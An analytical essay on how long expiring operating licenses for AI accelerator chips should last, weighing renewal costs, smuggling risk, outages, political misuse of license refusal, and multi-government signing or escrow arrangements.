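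If a workstation reads files R times a second and each lease lasts t seconds, leases cut the number of checking messages to about 1 ÷ (1 + Rt) of what it would be without them. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease eliminated about 90 percent of them. The server's total load was then within 5 percent of what it would have been with leases that never expired. Longer leases would have reduced the load only slightly more, and would have made crashes more disruptive.

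Lengthening chip licenses brings diminishing returns. Moving from daily to weekly licenses reduces renewals from 365 a year to 52. Moving to 30-day licenses reduces them to about 12, and yearly licenses save only 11 more. Unless each renewal is expensive, most of the savings come from lengthening the license to a month.

Gray and Cheriton also found that a very short lease can be worse than none. If the lease runs out before it reaches the workstation, other users still have to wait for it, but its holder gets no benefit. Similarly, a one-day calendar license would expire before a courier could deliver it to a site two days away.

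The idea has since spread to large databases such as Spanner and CockroachDB, according to *LeaseGuard* (2025). Lease theory is a good guide to the overhead of renewal, but not to how much smuggling a short term would prevent, because these systems don't have to deal with smugglers. Gray and Cheriton's guarantees exclude some "Byzantine" failures, in which part of a system behaves arbitrarily or deceptively. They also depend on accurate clocks, since a workstation with a slow clock could keep using an expired lease. And a file server immediately receives a request when someone wants to change a file, whereas a license issuer may not learn for a year that a chip is missing.

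### Four settings

The next table applies the cost model to four kinds of customer. The first three columns of costs are per chip per year, and the last is a one-time expected loss per chip shipped. All the inputs are assumptions, with harm of $50 per day of diverted use:

- At a trusted domestic cloud, a renewal costs 10 cents and thieves take 0.1 percent of chips a year.
- At a cloud company in a country with a high risk of diversion, a renewal costs $1, including a location check, and 10 percent of chips go missing each year.
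- At a disconnected government site with 1,000 chips, a courier trip costs $1,000, or $1 per chip, and 0.1 percent of chips go missing each year.
- A new chip ships with a license already loaded, and smugglers divert 1 percent of chips on the way.

| Term | Trusted domestic cloud | Cloud in a high-risk country | Disconnected government site | New chip with a preloaded license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
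| 1 day | $37 | $368 | $365 | $0.50 |
| 7 days | $5.40 | $70 | $52 | $3.50 |
| 30 days | $2.00 | $87 | $13 | $15 |
| 90 days | $2.70 | $229 | $6.30 | $45 |
| 365 days | $9.20 | $914 | $10 | $183 |

For the trusted domestic cloud, the costs of 30-day and 90-day licenses differ by less than a dollar a year per chip, and each chip costs about $30,000. Outages matter more. The three-day outage considered earlier would cost about $158 per chip under daily licenses, $3 under weekly ones and nothing under longer ones. Either 30 or 90 days would be reasonable, and 90 gives staff a month to fix a failed renewal. The government can also take a domestic company to court, so it has less need for a quick cutoff. A yearly license appears to cost little on average, but a burglar who stole a freshly licensed chip could use it for a year.

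Weekly licenses cost the least in the high-risk country, though only $17 less than 30-day ones. This assumes the issuer always refuses a diverted chip at its next renewal. If each check has a 10 percent chance of exposing the diversion, the cost rises to about $385 a year for weekly licenses and $1,440 for 30-day licenses renewed at expiry. A 30-day license renewed every week would cost about $500. The extra $115 over a weekly license protects the owner against outages of up to 23 days. A two-week outage would cost a chip on weekly licenses about $710 in lost rent, so the extra cost would pay for itself if one happened every six years.

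These figures depend on the issuer having something useful to check. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to send inspectors to overseas cloud companies and require its tracking software. An issuer could review the software's reports every week and use inspections to check their accuracy. It would also need to audit who uses the chips, since neither method would expose secret rentals.

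For the disconnected site, 90 days is cheapest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that such sites renew whenever a connection or physical delivery is available. Burglary is unlikely at a guarded government building, but a foreign government might use the chips for something it had promised not to do. Thirty-day licenses would require about eight more courier trips a year than 90-day ones, at a cost of $8,000. That is small compared with the roughly $30 million cost of the site's chips, so an issuer that distrusted the host could reasonably insist on monthly renewal. A yearly license makes sense only if the issuer trusts the host almost completely.

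A new chip doesn't need a license during shipping, and one loaded in advance would help only someone who diverted the chip. The server's maker may need short licenses to test the hardware, but the chip should then ship without one. The owner would request the first license on arrival, and the issuer would check that the chip had reached its declared site. This license should last only about a week, even for a customer that will later get longer ones. A dishonest buyer could activate the chips at the declared site and then move them, and a short first license would force an early second check. The issuer would need to respond quickly, since the owner of 10,000 H100s would lose about $677,000 in rent for each day's delay in activating them.

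### Terms that depend on risk or record

If the right term differs so much between customers, an issuer could set a separate term for each. Gray and Cheriton proposed choosing lease terms by file and by workstation, and planned to study terms that adapt to observed behavior. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* similarly suggests that authorities could shorten or lengthen the interval between required firmware updates as circumstances change.

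Under the cost model, license terms should vary less than risk does. If renewals cost the same at two sites but one has 100 times the diversion rate, that site's term should be a tenth as long as the other's.

Basing terms on a customer's location or business is fairly simple, though it could encourage smugglers to set up companies wherever the terms are longest. Basing them on a customer's record is riskier. Suppose a new customer starts with a 7-day license, and each successful renewal doubles the term up to a limit of 90 days. A reseller could wait 105 days for its first 90-day license and then start smuggling chips. Even a long relationship is weak evidence of honesty, since Megaspeed was a certified Nvidia partner for about 19 months before Nvidia stopped selling to it.

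An issuer should lengthen terms only after evidence that is hard to fake, such as a surprise inspection in which randomly chosen chips prove their identity. It could shorten them after warning signs, such as failed location checks or purchases much larger than the customer's known business could support. But a shorter term applies only from the next renewal, so a customer that comes under suspicion the day after receiving a 90-day license can still use it for 89 days. Long terms also make trusted sites more attractive to burglars, so even customers with the best records shouldn't get year-long licenses.

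Variable terms give the issuer more discretion, which it could abuse, for example by putting a disfavored customer on daily licenses without formally refusing it a license. Public criteria and a right to appeal a shortened term would make such abuse harder.

### Randomly staggered expiry

Giving licenses random lengths wouldn't catch smugglers off guard, because the owner has to know when each license ends in order to renew it. An issuer that wants surprise should instead check chips at random times, as 5G CATS does.

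Random license lengths spread out renewals. Suppose chips have 30-day licenses and renew at expiry. After a ten-day outage, a third of them will need new licenses at once. If the new licenses all last exactly 30 days, they will expire together the next month, and a second outage at that moment would stop all of those chips. If each license lasts a random 20 to 40 days, the next renewals will be spread over 20 days.

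Choosing license lengths at random between 20 and 40 days, instead of fixing them at 30, gives thieves slightly more use of stolen chips. The average time left on a license at a random moment rises from 15 days to 15.6, because that moment is more likely to fall within a long license than a short one. The maximum rises from 30 days to 40. Random lengths between 20 and 30 days would keep the maximum at 30 but require about 20 percent more renewals. With either range, chips in the same training job should share an expiry date, so the issuer should pick one random length for each job.

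### The power to stop lawful users

The calculations so far assume that the issuer refuses licenses only for good reasons, but a government might also stop renewals to win a trade dispute or punish a country for its foreign policy. Suppose the issuer refuses every customer in a country and an appeal takes 30 days. With licenses of 30 days or less, every chip would stop working before the ruling. With 90-day licenses a third would stop, and with yearly licenses about 8 percent would.

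*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the main objection to remote disabling is that many states will reject a system that gives one authority so much geopolitical leverage. It rates the political feasibility of remote disabling as "speculative", the lowest of its four grades.

China has already objected to the possibility of remote shutdown. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature, according to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Fortune (2025) reported that an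 Nvidia spokesperson denied the chips had backdoors that would "give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

The regulator's claim shows how a rival government might respond to operating licenses, though it doesn't establish that anyone could shut down an H20. The American bill introduced that May proposed only location verification. If a US agency could actually stop chips abroad by withholding a license file, China would have a much stronger argument to make to buyers in other countries.

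Nvidia opposed disabling mechanisms too. Its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a "gift to hackers" and a single point of failure. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. The post also compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

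The hacking argument applies only partly to operating licenses. NVIDIA was criticizing controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", whereas buyers would know about a license. An expiring license also has no "off" command for a hacker to send, and someone who stole the signing key could unlock chips but not stop them. But a hacker could keep the issuer offline until licenses ran out. If chips renew with a third of the term left, the first chips would stop eight hours into the outage under daily licenses and ten days into it under 30-day licenses. The objection is strong against daily licenses and much weaker against monthly ones. A design flaw could also stop lawful chips whatever the license length, as Petrie acknowledged.

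The parking brake comparison is harder to answer, because the issuer can refuse a lawful owner. Nvidia has since moved some way toward outside control. In 2025 it defended monitoring software as something customers chose to use, but it now requires overseas neoclouds to run the software. According to Udinmwen, the company described protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership as "core priorities". The software can't turn chips off, but a foreign customer who read that statement might not want Nvidia to be the issuer.

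### Replies from advocates

One reply is to have several governments share the power to sign licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a license could need signatures from any one of them, a majority or all. These rules have very different effects, because a chip stops when it doesn't get enough signatures.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Governments a smuggler must deceive |
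|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Requiring all three signatures makes the owner's position worse, since any one government can stop the chip. Requiring only one protects the owner best but lets a smuggler apply to the least careful government. Requiring two of three is a sensible compromise, and Petrie also gave two thirds as an example. It would reassure a foreign buyer only if the three governments were independent, since three close allies might all refuse together.

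Requiring more than one party to sign each renewal also favors longer terms. If two governments sign one after the other and each takes three days, a renewal takes six days. An owner who starts renewing with a third of the term left would then need a term of at least 18 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no prototype of such a system exists and that nobody has settled what should happen when a signer doesn't respond.

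Another reply is to limit the effect of a refusal. For example, the baseline ruleset would let chips keep doing approved work without a license. An issuer could also guarantee each customer a minimum term, such as 90 days. But if it did so by signing 90-day licenses, a thief could also keep using stolen chips until their licenses expired. Licenses that long would also weaken the emergency brake that Petrie wanted. If regulators halted all renewals because of a dangerous AI system, half the chips would still be running 45 days later.

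A legal guarantee could avoid the first problem. Licenses might last only a week, but the issuer would have to keep renewing them for 90 days after giving notice of a refusal, as long as the chips passed their location checks. Stolen chips would still stop within a week, while an owner in a political dispute would have three months to appeal. *Resourced Authority* recommends a similar approach for AI agents, a "pause-and-review with due process" instead of an instant kill switch. It also sets a lower bar for letting an agent continue than for letting it start. A chip issuer could likewise require stronger evidence to refuse a renewal than to refuse a first license.

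The issuer might break a legal guarantee. A foreign company may doubt that a US court would order the US government to keep signing licenses during a crisis. *Resourced Authority* points out that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority, and mentions an escrow agent (a neutral third party) as one possible holder. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer could give such an agent 13 weekly licenses per chip in advance, and the agent could release one each week if the chip was still in place. Petrie's 2025 design needs a new signature for each random number, so the agent would need its own signing key. In either case, the buyer and the issuer would have to find an agent they both trusted, and the issuer would have to give up its power to stop those chips at short notice, even in an emergency.
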